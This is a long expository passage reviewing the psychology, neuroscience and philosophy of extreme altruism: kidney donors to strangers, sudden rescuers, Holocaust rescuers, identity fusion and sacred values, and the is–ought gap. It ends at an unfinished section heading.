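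Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has led most of the research on these donors. She had previously studied psychopathic people, who tend to respond weakly to signs of fear in others, and wondered whether very altruistic people would show the opposite pattern. For *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), her team scanned 19 donors and 20 controls who had not donated. The donors' right amygdala was about 8 per cent larger and responded more strongly to fearful faces. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review, the size difference remained after the team adjusted for total brain size, and the donors responded less than controls to angry faces.

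Marsh's team concluded that donors and psychopaths are at opposite ends of a "caring continuum". But the evidence about psychopaths' brains is less consistent than reviews have suggested, so it is unclear what being their opposite means. Donors' sensitivity to fearful faces has some independent support. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who have pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities are also unusually good at recognising fear.

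In 2017, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and others looked for a link between kidney donation and parental care. In rodents, connections between the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey help parents protect distressed young. The researchers scanned donors and controls as they considered people in need, sometimes flashing images of distress too briefly for them to notice consciously. In those trials, activity in the two regions was more closely linked in donors than in controls, as Preston's theory would predict. However, the periaqueductal grey also helps control pain and defensive reactions, so its activity alone does not show that donors were responding as parents.

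Marsh's team then tested 25 donors and 27 controls to see whether donors share a stranger's pain. Each participant briefly met a woman who was attached to a device that pressed painfully on her thumbnail. From inside the scanner, the participant watched live video of the woman's hand. One tone meant that she was safe and another that the device might hurt her after a wait of 6 to 15 seconds. The device stayed off in a third of the threatening trials, which kept the outcome uncertain. Later, the participant went through the same procedure.

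*Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018) reports that anterior insula activity for one's own experience and for a stranger's overlapped more in donors than in controls, both during pain and during the wait for it. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' view that people ordinarily show this overlap only for those close to them.

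Two experiences can activate the same brain region through different neurons, so O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues examined the same scans in more detail in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019). They trained a computer program to distinguish a participant's brain activity when she was about to be hurt from her activity when she was safe. They then tested whether the program could make the same distinction for the stranger, using the participant's brain activity as she watched. Using activity in the left anterior insula, it did this better for donors than for controls. They found a similar difference between the groups for the pain itself in the right anterior insula, the cingulate cortex and a region involved in planning movement.

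Before another round, the researchers asked everyone to imagine how the stranger felt. The groups' responses to her pain then no longer differed significantly, but their responses to her fear still did. Psychopathic offenders had also responded more like other people when researchers asked them to empathise. Perhaps most people can share a stranger's pain if they try, and donors do it without being asked. But the donor study had only 52 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a remaining difference.

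Donors and controls gave similar ratings of how much pain and fear the stranger felt. Marsh's team took this as a sign that scans detect something self-reports miss. The similar ratings could also mean that the difference in the scans has little effect on what people notice or feel. Even if donors share more of a stranger's fear, that is empathy in the narrow sense, which can lead to concern or to personal distress.

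### Valuing strangers or overriding selfishness

Donors might be overriding a selfish impulse, or they might value strangers' welfare more than other people do. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) tested both possibilities in a preregistered study of 77 donors and controls. In a scanner, participants made social discounting choices, which measure how generosity changes with social distance. The researchers expected signs of effort and more activity in the temporoparietal junction if donors were overriding selfishness.

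They found neither. The groups differed in the amygdala and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity rose with the value that the discounting formula assigned to the other person's gain. Most of the women with basolateral amygdala damage gave less to distant people than healthy women did, which is some evidence that the amygdala contributes to generosity as well as reflecting it.

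The scans support the conclusion that strangers' gains weigh more in donors' choices. Georgetown University's *The neuroscience behind superhuman acts of generosity* goes further and interprets them as showing that donors "genuinely care more" about strangers' welfare. But a donor who wanted above all to obey God, or to live up to a principle, could give strangers' gains the same weight. The scans also can't show how donors came to choose this way. A donor might find generosity easy now because he spent years training himself out of selfishness.

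The team also tried to make ordinary people more like donors. They randomly assigned 25 controls to loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well. After the training, they were no more generous, their brain activity was no closer to the donors', and they found the choices harder. Because the training did not change how much they valued strangers' gains, the experiment could not show whether such a change would make people more generous.

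### How donors differ from other people

In the largest comparison, Rhoads and colleagues gave questionnaires to 347 altruists of six kinds and 207 controls. Of the altruists, 132 had given a kidney to a stranger. The others had donated a kidney to a particular person, donated part of their liver, donated bone marrow, worked in humanitarian aid or received a medal for a heroic rescue.

Three measures best separated altruists from controls:

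- **Honesty-humility.** This personality trait is roughly an unwillingness to exploit other people for personal gain. Five of the six groups scored higher than controls, and the exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12.
- **Social discounting.** The discount rate k of people who had given a kidney to a stranger was about a quarter of the controls', though the data are compatible with anything from a tenth to two-thirds. In the earlier example, a person with a k of 0.05 would give up about 13 for a stranger. With a quarter of that k, she would give up about 36.
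- **Personal distress.** Both groups of kidney donors, the rescuers and the aid workers reported less of a tendency to become upset in emergencies.

Less steep discounting was not consistently linked to helping strangers. People who had given a kidney to a particular person also discounted less steeply than controls, but marrow donors, whose recipients were strangers, did not differ reliably from controls. Low discounting may depend more on how much someone is willing to give up than on who benefits. Honesty-humility is itself close to a definition of unselfishness, so a high score describes donors more than it explains why they donated.

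Altruists did not stand out for boldness, agreeableness or self-rated empathy. But when Rhoads and colleagues asked two representative samples of Americans to describe such altruists, the respondents expected them to be more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious than average.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger with 176 controls and with 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations. They reported the results in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) and *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026). The table combines their results for organ donors with the earlier comparisons. A dash means that the researchers did not report the comparison.

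| Donors compared with controls | 2016 (16 donors) | 2022 (61 donors) | 2023 (132 donors) | 2025–26 (65 donors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity to distant people | – | – | Higher | Higher |
| Personal distress | No difference | – | Lower | – |
| Empathic concern | Higher | – | No difference | Higher |
| Moral concern about harm | – | Higher | – | No difference |
| Moral concern about fairness | – | No difference | – | Lower on one of two scales |
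| Group loyalty | – | No difference | – | Lower on one scale, higher on another |
| Impartial beneficence | – | Higher | – | Higher |

Impartial beneficence is the belief that people should do the most good they can for anyone, however distant, even if it requires personal sacrifice. Donors differed from controls in the same way in both the 2022 and 2025 samples on no other moral view. The scale includes the statement that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, but Amormino and colleagues found the same result without that item. Donors may still have come to hold the general belief more firmly after donating.

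The donors in the 2022 study were like everyone else on most basic values, including benevolence, power and pleasure. In the 2025 paper, organ donors expressed as much moral concern as controls for friends and family, and more for outsiders and even villains, so they do not seem to care about strangers at the expense of people close to them.

People who are very generous to strangers evidently don't all share one psychological profile. The effective altruists did better than controls on several tests of reasoning, while the organ donors did worse on one and better on another. The effective altruists were also 1.18 standard deviations more willing than the organ donors to endorse harming a few people to benefit many. The effective altruists gave away about 16 per cent of their income and the organ donors about 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for controls.

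### Did these differences lead to the donation?

Marsh's team tested donors after their operations, so donating may have caused some of the differences. A donor might start to see herself as unselfish and answer questionnaires to match. Rhoads and colleagues reply that donors did not rate themselves as especially empathic, and that their scores did not match the public's idea of an altruist. This is a good reply about the questionnaires, but it does not address the brain scans. Someone who has waited for and recovered from surgery may well react more strongly to a stranger who is waiting to be hurt.

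The thumbnail experiment may have shown such an effect. Donors needed an average pressure of 40 pounds per square inch to feel the pain that controls felt at 26. The brain differences remained when O'Connell and colleagues adjusted for pressure, but this adjustment could not remove other effects of having had an operation.

Transplant centres also influence who becomes a donor. *Psychiatric Assessment of a Non-Related Altruistic Living Kidney Donor* (Marşap and Ekmekci, 2026) describes a 53-year-old man in Ankara who had psychiatric interviews, a long personality questionnaire and a Rorschach inkblot test. If centres turn away anxious candidates, donors will report little personal distress even if anxious people volunteer as often as others. Screening can't be the whole explanation, because rescuers and aid workers, who weren't screened by transplant centres, also reported little distress.

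The choice of controls also matters. For the pain experiment, Marsh's team excluded controls who were interested in learning about living donation, which made the two groups more different than donors are from the general public. But people who volunteer for psychology experiments tend to be more generous than average, which would make the groups more alike.

The evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. The 2018 and 2019 papers describe the same 25 donors, and the 2025 and 2026 papers describe the same 65. Marsh co-authored all the comparisons between organ donors and controls described here. Another laboratory should repeat the brain studies in particular with its own donors, since each study compared only a few dozen people.

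Researchers could test people before they donate by scanning those who have just contacted a transplant centre. They could then compare the people who donate with those whom the centre rejects for medical reasons. Only the donors would have had the operation, so if the rejected volunteers had the same brain responses, surgery could not be the cause. Following the general public would be hard, because at the 2021 donation rate, a million American adults would include fewer than 20 donors over ten years, though one person whom Amormino and colleagues recruited as a control did later donate a kidney.

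Even differences that existed before donation would not fully explain a decision to donate. Rhoads and colleagues modelled who was an altruist using discounting, honesty-humility and a few other measures. Given one altruist and one control, their model would score the altruist higher about 76 per cent of the time. Each extra point of honesty-humility raised the odds of being an altruist by 84 per cent. But if a trait nearly doubles odds of two in a million, almost everyone with it will still not donate.

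### The reasons donors give

Donors most often say they acted out of concern for the recipient, according to Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues. Wilks and colleagues, citing the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar, say that extreme altruists in general give reasons ranging from religious faith to the utilitarian aim of maximising everyone's welfare. *Willingness to Become a Living Kidney Donor to a Stranger*, a Polish survey of dialysis staff, cites interview research in which motives for donating were mixed or ambiguous.

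Many donors do not remember reasoning much about the decision. One told Marsh's laboratory that it was "an instant no-brainer", and another that it felt "comfortable and natural and fast". This fits the valuation account, since someone who gives great weight to a stranger's life has an easy choice. But these donors are recalling a decision that turned out well, and a quick decision can rest on beliefs formed long before. David, for example, had learned about donors years before he volunteered.

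The neural account is compatible with the donors' own reasons. Suppose one donor believes God wants her to help the sick, and another has calculated that his kidney will do more good in someone else. Both might give a stranger's life the same high value, and their scans might look alike, but their reasons would still predict different behaviour. If they learned that the transplant was unlikely to work, he might withdraw, while she might go ahead because she had made a promise to God. She might reconsider if she lost her faith, but his decision doesn't depend on faith.

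### Differences between places and years

Kidney donations to strangers in the United States rose 83 per cent, from 258 in 2017 to 473 in 2021. Americans' brains cannot have changed enough in four years to explain the increase. If only one adult in a thousand values strangers as highly as a typical donor does, that is about 258,000 Americans, of whom fewer than one in 500 gave a kidney in 2021. A small change in how many of them hear about donation, or find a transplant centre willing to accept them, could therefore greatly change the number of donors.

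Donation rates also vary by place. Wilks and colleagues cite estimates of more than 1,000 donations to strangers in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. That is roughly 15 per million people in the UK and 12 per million in the US, even though UK law did not allow such donations until 2006. Northern Ireland, which has about 1.9 million people, had its hundredth donor in February 2025, which makes more than 50 per million. That donor, Aly Coyle, gave a kidney to a six-year-old boy in England. Local publicity, a well-run transplant service, or a few early donors whose example others followed could explain the difference.

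About 92 per cent of Americans who give a kidney to a stranger are white. Amormino and colleagues point out that white Americans have better access to health care, trust it more and are less likely to have conditions such as diabetes that rule out donation. Black Americans are overrepresented among people honoured for heroic rescues, so the racial imbalance among kidney donors is poor evidence about who cares for strangers. The law can also stop willing people from donating, as in Poland, where giving a kidney to a stranger was illegal when dialysis staff were surveyed about whether to legalise it.

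## People who risk or give their lives

Some people take a much greater risk of dying than kidney donors do. The Carnegie Hero Fund honours civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save others. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the fund's medal in 2016 died in the attempt. One recipient, ten-year-old Kiera Larsen, saved a two-year-old from an oncoming car, which then struck and killed her.

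Emergency rescuers, people who hid Jews from the Nazis, and soldiers who die for their comrades may need different explanations, though writers on altruism often group them together. A passer-by who pulls a stranger from a burning car has minutes at most to decide, while a family hiding a stranger has to accept the danger every day, sometimes for years. A soldier may face as much danger as either, but he faces it for people he knows or for a cause he shares.

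### Sudden rescue

Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, asked whether rescuers act on impulse or first have to overcome their fear. They searched news reports for interviews with Carnegie medallists and found 51 who had described how they decided to act. These medallists were aged 15 to 77, and 82 per cent were men. One, a 21-year-old student named Christine Marty, had saved a 69-year-old trapped in a car during a flash flood. She said she was thankful she had been able to "act and not think about it".

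Online participants then rated the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, they also rated other people's statements about times they had followed their intuition or reasoned carefully. The rescuers' statements averaged 2.6, close to 2.8 for the intuitive statements and far from 6.2 for the careful ones. Software found words related to restraint in about 14 per cent of the rescuers' statements, compared with 40 per cent of the careful ones.

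Rand and Epstein tested whether the rescuers acted fast only because they had to. They asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and rescuers judged to have more time did not describe their decisions as more deliberate. But the readers were guessing, and a rescuer beside a burning car may not feel that a minute is enough time to reflect.

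Rand and Epstein suggest that people learn to help automatically because helping friends, relatives and colleagues usually benefits the helper, and that they sometimes follow this habit even when it could kill them. This account also treats help for strangers as a misfire, but of a learned habit rather than an evolved tendency. Its weakness is that almost everyone has had reason to learn such a habit, yet only some people attempt dangerous rescues, and everyday favours are not life-threatening. As with the kidney donors, a fast decision could also come from valuing strangers highly.

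The statements may also be a poor record of what the rescuers thought. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that strong emotion can distort memory, and that the medallists who gave interviews may not be typical. Modesty could also distort the accounts. A man who told a reporter that he had weighed the danger and gone in anyway would sound boastful, so he might prefer to say he just did it. Rescuers do tend to play down what they did. According to Echoes & Reflections' *Those Who Dared to Rescue* (2021), a handout for students, almost all the people who rescued Jews said they did not think of themselves as heroes.

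Some of the statements are also hard to reduce to one number. Kermit Kubitz, 60, was stabbed in the ribs when he confronted a man who had stabbed a girl in a bakery. He called his reaction "just instinct", but he also remembered thinking that the man could kill him. He compared the girl to a member of his platoon and said that someone else would do the same for his daughter. His account combines instinct with an awareness of danger, loyalty and an idea of reciprocity.

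A quick response can be the result of long preparation. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* examines the accounts of two men who confronted the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. Frost said that while growing up in South Africa he had trained himself to "override" his fear when someone else was in need. Gallant, a prisoner, told a parole board that his part in the events was "more instinctive and selfless" than the violence that had sent him to prison. He may well have been right, but he was asking for early release, which gave him a reason to describe his actions favorably.

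Confidence also matters. *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley, 2005) describes a 1981 study that compared people who had intervened in dangerous crimes with similar people who never had. Those who intervened tended to be willing to take risks on principle. They also saw themselves as competent because they were strong, knew first aid, or had training or experience in dealing with crime. This fits Preston's theory that people respond to urgent distress when they know how to help. However, some of the people who had never intervened may never have witnessed a dangerous crime.

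If rescuers' accounts are roughly accurate, brain research on sudden rescue should focus on fast responses to danger and distress. How much people value strangers in calmer choices may be a poor guide to such rescues. In a study by Rhoads and colleagues, Carnegie medallists did not discount strangers' gains reliably less than controls did, although the study tested at most 27 medallists.

### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

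Even on generous estimates, no more than one in 200 people under Nazi occupation helped to rescue Jews. The sociologist Nechama Tec, who survived with the help of paid rescuers, estimates that fewer than a fifth of rescuers did it for money (Tec, *A Glimmer of Light*). The others risked their lives, and often their families' lives, for people who could offer them little in return. Maria N., who sheltered 30 Jews in her home in Poland, said that she was always afraid but that "there was no choice but to do the only decent thing".

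The best-known study of these rescuers is by Samuel Oliner, a sociologist who had himself escaped from Nazi Europe, and his wife Pearl. Oliner and Oliner (1988), in *The Altruistic Personality*, compared rescuers with people who had lived under the same occupation without rescuing anyone. Their project had a sample of about 700, including survivors. Einolf (2010), in *Does extensivity form part of the altruistic personality*, explains that they reduced about 150 questionnaire variables to four factors, and that rescuers scored higher on all four on average:

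- attachment to their families
- friendships with Jews
- broad social commitments
- belief in equality

The Oliners called this combination "extensivity", meaning a tendency to form committed relationships and to accept responsibility for many kinds of people. They thought the non-rescuers also had moral commitments but limited them to their families and social groups. They traced the difference to upbringing. In a passage reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue*, they argue that rescuers actively looked for chances to help, and that values learned from their parents "prompted and sustained their involvement".

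Einolf tested part of this theory using an American survey that began with 3,032 adults in 1995. Participants said how obliged they would feel to help family and strangers in various situations. Almost everyone feels more obliged to a child than to a friend, and to a friend than to a stranger, but for some people the difference is much smaller. Those people were more likely to volunteer and give to charity. The result supports the idea of extensivity, but volunteering and giving to charity are very different from risking one's life to hide a fugitive.

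Midlarsky and colleagues provide a better comparison for rescuers. In 1991 they interviewed 80 rescuers who had since moved to North America, 73 bystanders and 43 people who had left Europe before the war. Most of the bystanders had lived on the same street as a rescuer and had given no help, some even when asked. The interviewers said they were studying the lives of older immigrants and did not mention the war until everyone had completed the personality questionnaires. The researchers also chose rescuers who had never been honoured or interviewed, since public praise might have changed how they saw themselves.

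The table shows the average scores on five of the seven measures. Each measure has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row. "Altruistic moral reasoning" measures how much people appeal to principles they have made their own when they discuss stories in which someone's needs conflict with those of a possible helper.

| | Rescuers | Bystanders | Pre-war emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
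| Altruistic moral reasoning | 10.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Social responsibility | 34.3 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| Empathic concern | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| Risk taking | 25.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Tolerance | 31.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 |

The emigrants are the most informative group, because they had no chance to be either rescuers or bystanders. If the bystanders had been unusually callous, the emigrants should have resembled the rescuers. On most measures the emigrants were much closer to the bystanders, so the rescuers appear to have been exceptional. A formula based on personality alone correctly classified 84 per cent of the rescuers and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would probably be less accurate for new people, because the researchers tested it on the same people they used to derive it. They also compared two extremes, leaving out anyone who had given a fugitive a meal or a bed for one night.

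A more serious difficulty is that the interviews took place 46 years after the war. Risking death for two years to protect a stranger might well have made someone more confident, more principled and more concerned about others. The Oliners' evidence has the same weakness, because their subjects were recalling motives and childhoods from about forty years earlier. A rescuer who now sees herself as taking after her parents may remember their kindness better than a bystander remembers his parents' kindness.

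Not all rescuers had parents who meant to teach them tolerance. Midlarsky and colleagues describe Manya, the 11-year-old daughter of an anti-Semitic couple, who persuaded a young Jewish man to hide in the cellar of an abandoned building near her house. For two years she brought him supplies, often giving up her own food.

### The importance of being asked

The sociologists Varese and Yaish (2000) reanalysed the Oliners' data and put much more weight on circumstances. In *The importance of being asked*, they found that a direct request for help made rescue much more likely, and that few of those who were asked refused. In other accounts too, Jews seeking help nearly always made the first move. Some people in the Warsaw ghetto, where the telephones still worked, rang Christian friends until they found one who would take them in. *The Rescue of Jews by Non-Jews* describes a rare exception, a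 Polish couple who decided to save someone but did not know any Jews, so the husband befriended a worker in a Jewish labour gang and offered him shelter.

Few people refused, but this does not mean that most of the population would have helped if asked. Asking the wrong person could be fatal, so Jews tended to approach people they already knew or to use go-betweens they trusted. Varese and Yaish conclude that future rescuers were asked because they had shown a willingness to help.

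Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 adults would hide a fugitive. If fugitives asked 20 adults at random, probably only one would agree. If the fugitives were good at judging character, perhaps 18 of the 20 would agree, so 90% of requests would succeed even though only 5% of the adults were willing. The other 32 willing adults would never be asked, and a researcher might later count them as bystanders.

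Character and circumstances could therefore both have been essential. In this example, almost every rescuer is unusually willing to help, but most people who are that willing do not become rescuers. The Oliners were right to look for differences between people, but they went too far when they wrote that circumstances did not determine who took part.

Being asked could also draw people in gradually. Fogelman writes in *The Rescuer Self* that most rescuers did not start a rescue on their own, and that their commitment usually grew over time. They had to make the first decision quickly, knowing that someone would die if they refused. They also had to believe they could succeed, since they "were neither fools nor suicidal". Someone who agreed to hide a fugitive for one night might find it harder to send them away the next morning than to have refused at the door.

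These findings have different implications for an explanation centred on the brain. If the Oliners are right, rescuers had lasting dispositions whose neural basis researchers could in principle have found. But friendships with Jews and beliefs about equality come from a person's history, so a full explanation would have to include that history as well as the resulting brain state. If Varese and Yaish are right, two neighbours could have had the same disposition and the same response to a stranger's distress, but only one was asked for help, and no earlier brain scan could have shown which one that would be.

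Local culture also affected rescue. In *Embracing the Other* (Oliner, Oliner and colleagues, 1992), Pearl Oliner notes that rescue in Denmark seems to have expressed the country's political traditions, while some Dutch Reformed Christians helped Jews because they saw them as God's chosen people. In a May 2026 lecture, the historian Mary Fulbrook, who is working on rescue and survival across Europe (Fulbrook, 2026), connected non-Jews' responses to local power structures and to their sense of community.

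Varese and Yaish's findings also mean that many of the people rescuers helped were not strictly strangers, because they were friends or came with a friend's recommendation. But in many cases, as Einolf notes, rescuers did help complete strangers, and those cases are the hardest to explain. The political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed Holocaust rescuers, Carnegie medallists and philanthropists, and concluded that they shared a view of all humanity as one. Psychologists have found a much stronger version of this sense of unity among people who are willing to die for a group.

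### Dying for one's own group

Identity fusion is a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. Unlike people who only identify with a group, fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals, have close ties to the other members and feel personally responsible for what happens to them. Researchers usually measure fusion by showing people pictures of a small circle, for the person, and a large one, for the group, and asking which picture best represents the relationship. Fused people choose the one in which the small circle is completely inside the large one.

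In 2010, William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues tested fusion with versions of the trolley problem. They asked Spanish participants whether they would jump to their deaths in front of a runaway trolley to save a group of fellow Spaniards. Those who felt fused with Spain tended to say they would, while others were reluctant. In a second experiment, fused Spaniards were also willing to die for other Europeans, a larger group to which they belonged, but not for Americans.

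In 2011, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan civilians who had joined revolutionary battalions against Muammar Gaddafi. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* reports that almost half of the front-line fighters felt more fused with their battalion than with their families. These men had already risked their lives, so the finding is more relevant to real sacrifice than answers to hypothetical trolley problems. But the researchers surveyed them after the fighting had begun, so combat may have produced the fusion. Shared suffering is a known cause of fusion, although *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, published in December 2025, indicates that the effect fades.

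Fusion may work by making comrades feel like relatives. *Fusing concept to theory*, a 2025 review, describes evidence that identical twins are more fused with each other than non-identical twins are, and more willing to die for each other. Kin selection would predict this, since identical twins share all their genes. The review also cites studies in which feelings of kinship helped to explain why fused people said they would make extreme sacrifices for their country or football team. So a psychology that evolved to protect relatives may also respond to unrelated people who have fought or suffered together. In Choi and Bowles's model, groups of altruists who were hostile to outsiders won more wars, which suggests another reason why selection might have favoured this response.

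*Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* says that fusion blurs the distinction between helping the group and helping oneself. May's answer to Cialdini also applies to an egoist who might conclude from this that a fused soldier who dies for his battalion is really acting for himself. The soldier's desire is satisfied as long as his comrades benefit, and he won't be alive to benefit himself.

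Fusion alone rarely leads people to kill or die. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, a 2025 review, points out that most people are fused with their families. Studies of texts by violent extremists suggest that fusion becomes dangerous when people also believe that their group's existence is under threat, feel hostile towards outsiders and belong to a group that approves of violence. These studies examine people who did act, which is unusual in this field. But the texts were often meant to persuade others, so they may exaggerate how threatened the writers felt.

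### Militants and sacred values

People also say they would die for a value. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, studied this in Barcelona among supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group responsible for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. They surveyed 146 men from the city's Pakistani community. Of these, 45 met their criteria for radicalisation, and 30 agreed to be scanned. They counted a value as sacred to a man if he would not give it up for any material reward or change his mind because of other people's opinions. The topics included Indian rights over Kashmir and caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad.

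In the scanner, each man rated his willingness to fight and die for six of his sacred values and six non-sacred values. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. When the value was sacred, the men answered about 0.8 seconds faster and had less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal cortex. Hamid and colleagues concluded that choices about sacred values depend less on weighing costs and benefits.

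That interpretation is plausible, but it is another reverse inference. The men may instead have found their sacred values easier to rate. The difference remained after adjustments for response time, emotion and familiarity, which makes ease a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study also had no comparison group. Hamid and colleagues accept that less radical people might show a similar pattern, and so might parents asked whether they would die for their children.

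Hamid and colleagues also say that their results appear to rule out posturing. But a man who often boasts that he would die for Kashmir could repeat the boast quickly and with little thought. Even a sincere answer does not reliably predict what someone will do. In the original survey, 51 of the 146 men said they were willing to fight and die on their own. If most of them had meant it as a plan, this one sample would have produced dozens of attacks.

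The ratings changed even within one session. After the first round, the researchers falsely told the men that the local Pakistani community was, on average, less willing to fight and die for some of the values. The men then lowered their own ratings for both sacred and other values. This is encouraging for anyone trying to prevent violence, but it is also a reason to treat stated willingness as a measure of attitude.

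### What strangers lack

The best-supported explanations of why people die for others therefore rely on something that strangers do not share. Relatives share genes, and comrades share suffering, a threat or a cause. In the trolley experiments, people who would die for other Europeans would not die for Americans. An explanation of sacrifice for strangers has to show either how the group expands to include them or why group membership stops mattering.

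People may be able to fuse with humanity as a whole. Researchers have begun to study this idea, which would fit Monroe's interviews. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others’ political struggles* proposes that people can also fuse with a group they do not belong to. But the best evidence on fusion involves shared ordeals and hostile outsiders, and humanity has neither in the required sense. Supporting another group's struggle also means taking a side, which a person who rescues a drowning stranger does not do.

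Another possibility is that protecting any human life can become a sacred value. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, reports that convicted jihadists in Spanish prisons made more sacrifices for their religion than for their group. If people can put a value before their comrades, that value could be one that protects outsiders. Maria N.'s remark that she had no choice sounds like a refusal to trade a life against her own safety. In Midlarsky's study, principled moral reasoning distinguished rescuers from others more clearly than any other trait. However, rescuers considered whether their help would work, and nobody has tested whether they treat strangers' lives the way militants treat sacred values.

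Group membership may matter less in sudden rescues, because the sight of someone in urgent need may be enough to make some people act. That would not explain why Manya kept bringing food long after the first shock had passed.

### The dead and the bystanders

Nobody can interview or scan a person who died during a rescue, so studies of rescuers who survived may misjudge how careful rescuers are. They would overestimate it if the rescuers who die are those who thought least about the danger, and underestimate it if the dead hesitated for too long. Studies of Holocaust rescuers also miss people who died before researchers could reach them. Holocaust survivors gave Midlarsky's team the names of 115 rescuers, but by 1991 the researchers could find only 85 who were still alive.

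People who could have helped but did nothing are easier to find in principle, but few volunteer for a study of heroism. Midlarsky's 73 bystanders are a rare exception. Rand and Epstein had no such group, so their results cannot show that acting on impulse makes rescue more likely. Someone who froze on a riverbank might also say he had not thought about it. Researchers could use recordings from public places to identify everyone who saw an emergency, then interview those who stepped in and those who did not.

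Even a study with a perfect sample of bystanders would leave out the rescuers who were killed. On his 14th birthday, a boy named Hans insisted on joining his older brothers, who were taking food and firearms to Jews hiding in a forest. He knew the danger because his cousin had been murdered for doing similar work. A psychologist could have surveyed Hans decades later, but not his cousin.

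## Can facts about the brain explain what we ought to do?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what moves people to help. Suppose researchers had collected all such evidence about one person. Clare is about to give a kidney to a stranger. She knows only that he is 50 and on dialysis. When her brother asks why, she says, "I ought to help, and he needs it more." Neuroscientists have recorded every event in her brain from the moment she read about donation to the moment she phoned the transplant centre. They also know how her upbringing shaped her brain and how natural selection produced brains like it. Would anything be left to explain?

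Clare's answer contains two claims. The claim that he needs the kidney more than she does is largely factual, and doctors can check it by comparing his prospects on dialysis with hers after surgery. The claim that she ought to help is normative. The causal story would explain why she believes both claims, but it would not show that either is true, because false beliefs have causes too. Philosophers disagree about whether science could also explain what would make the normative claim true.

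### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In 1740, David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually turn his complaint into an argument:

1. Premises that only describe what is the case do not entail any conclusion about what ought to be.
2. A complete account of Clare's brain, upbringing and evolutionary history only describes what is the case.
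3. So the account does not entail that Clare ought to donate.

The argument has trivial exceptions but is otherwise hard to fault. "He is ill" entails "either he is ill or Clare ought to donate", but nobody could use this to find out what she ought to do. If Clare's ventromedial prefrontal cortex gives the patient's survival a high value, nothing follows about whether she should have the operation. We could conclude that she should if we added the premise that people ought to prevent a death when they can do so at little risk, but no brain scan could establish that premise.

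Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, reaches a similar conclusion about neuroscience in general, but adds that its findings can still change how people pursue the values they already have. For example, the small study in which loving-kindness meditation did not make people more generous gives a charity some reason to spend its money on something else, but only if it wants people to be more generous.

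Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not show that moral facts lie outside nature. Kidneys are part of nature, yet nobody can deduce an informative conclusion about them from premises that never mention them.

### Churchland's reply: solving problems without deduction

Patricia Churchland accepts that nobody can deduce an "ought" from facts about oxytocin, but she thinks this matters little. The Seven Pillars Institute explains that she distinguishes deriving an "ought" from inferring one. She uses "inferring" to mean figuring out what to do from what one knows. According to Churchland, people solve moral problems, like most other problems, by constraint satisfaction, which means looking for the option that best fits many considerations, even when some conflict.

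Suppose the patient needs a kidney within a year, Clare cannot take time off work before spring, and her daughter may one day need a transplant herself. Some American programmes give donors a voucher that helps a named relative get a kidney later. Clare could donate in spring and ask for a voucher for her daughter. No single fact entails this plan, but a sensible person could arrive at it, and medical research would help Clare understand the risks. In a passage quoted in *Churchland on morality and science* (2013), Churchland denies that science will "tell us for every dilemma what is right or wrong".

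Churchland is right that people rarely reach moral decisions by deduction, but whether a plan solves a problem depends on which considerations count. Clare's brother, who does not care about strangers, could leave out the patient's need and find that keeping the kidney fits everything else. Churchland can't say that he ought to consider that need without a moral judgement that constraint satisfaction does not supply. BMJ's *Morality as a Biological Phenomenon?* (2011) similarly argues that facts about oxytocin don't explain why altruism is good or when fellow-feeling should give way. One of its examples is an airline passenger who cannot bring himself to use force against a hijacker.

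Churchland could reasonably answer that evolution and upbringing have given nearly everyone some concern for others, and that ethics may neither have nor need a deeper foundation. Doctors treat patients without first proving that health is worth having. Requiring proof that suffering matters before relieving it would hold ethics to a stricter standard than medicine.

This answer works well where people share values, but less well where their inherited feelings conflict. People are often hostile to outsiders, and that hostility may have an evolutionary basis too. Churchland condemns the separation of migrant families at the American border, according to a review of her book *Conscience* in The Agonist. If she means that the policy is wrong, and not just that she dislikes it, she needs a reason to favor empathy over hostility. She could argue that the policy conflicts with its supporters' other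 values, but that argument would require reasoning about values as well as biology.

### Moore's open question and goodness as a natural property

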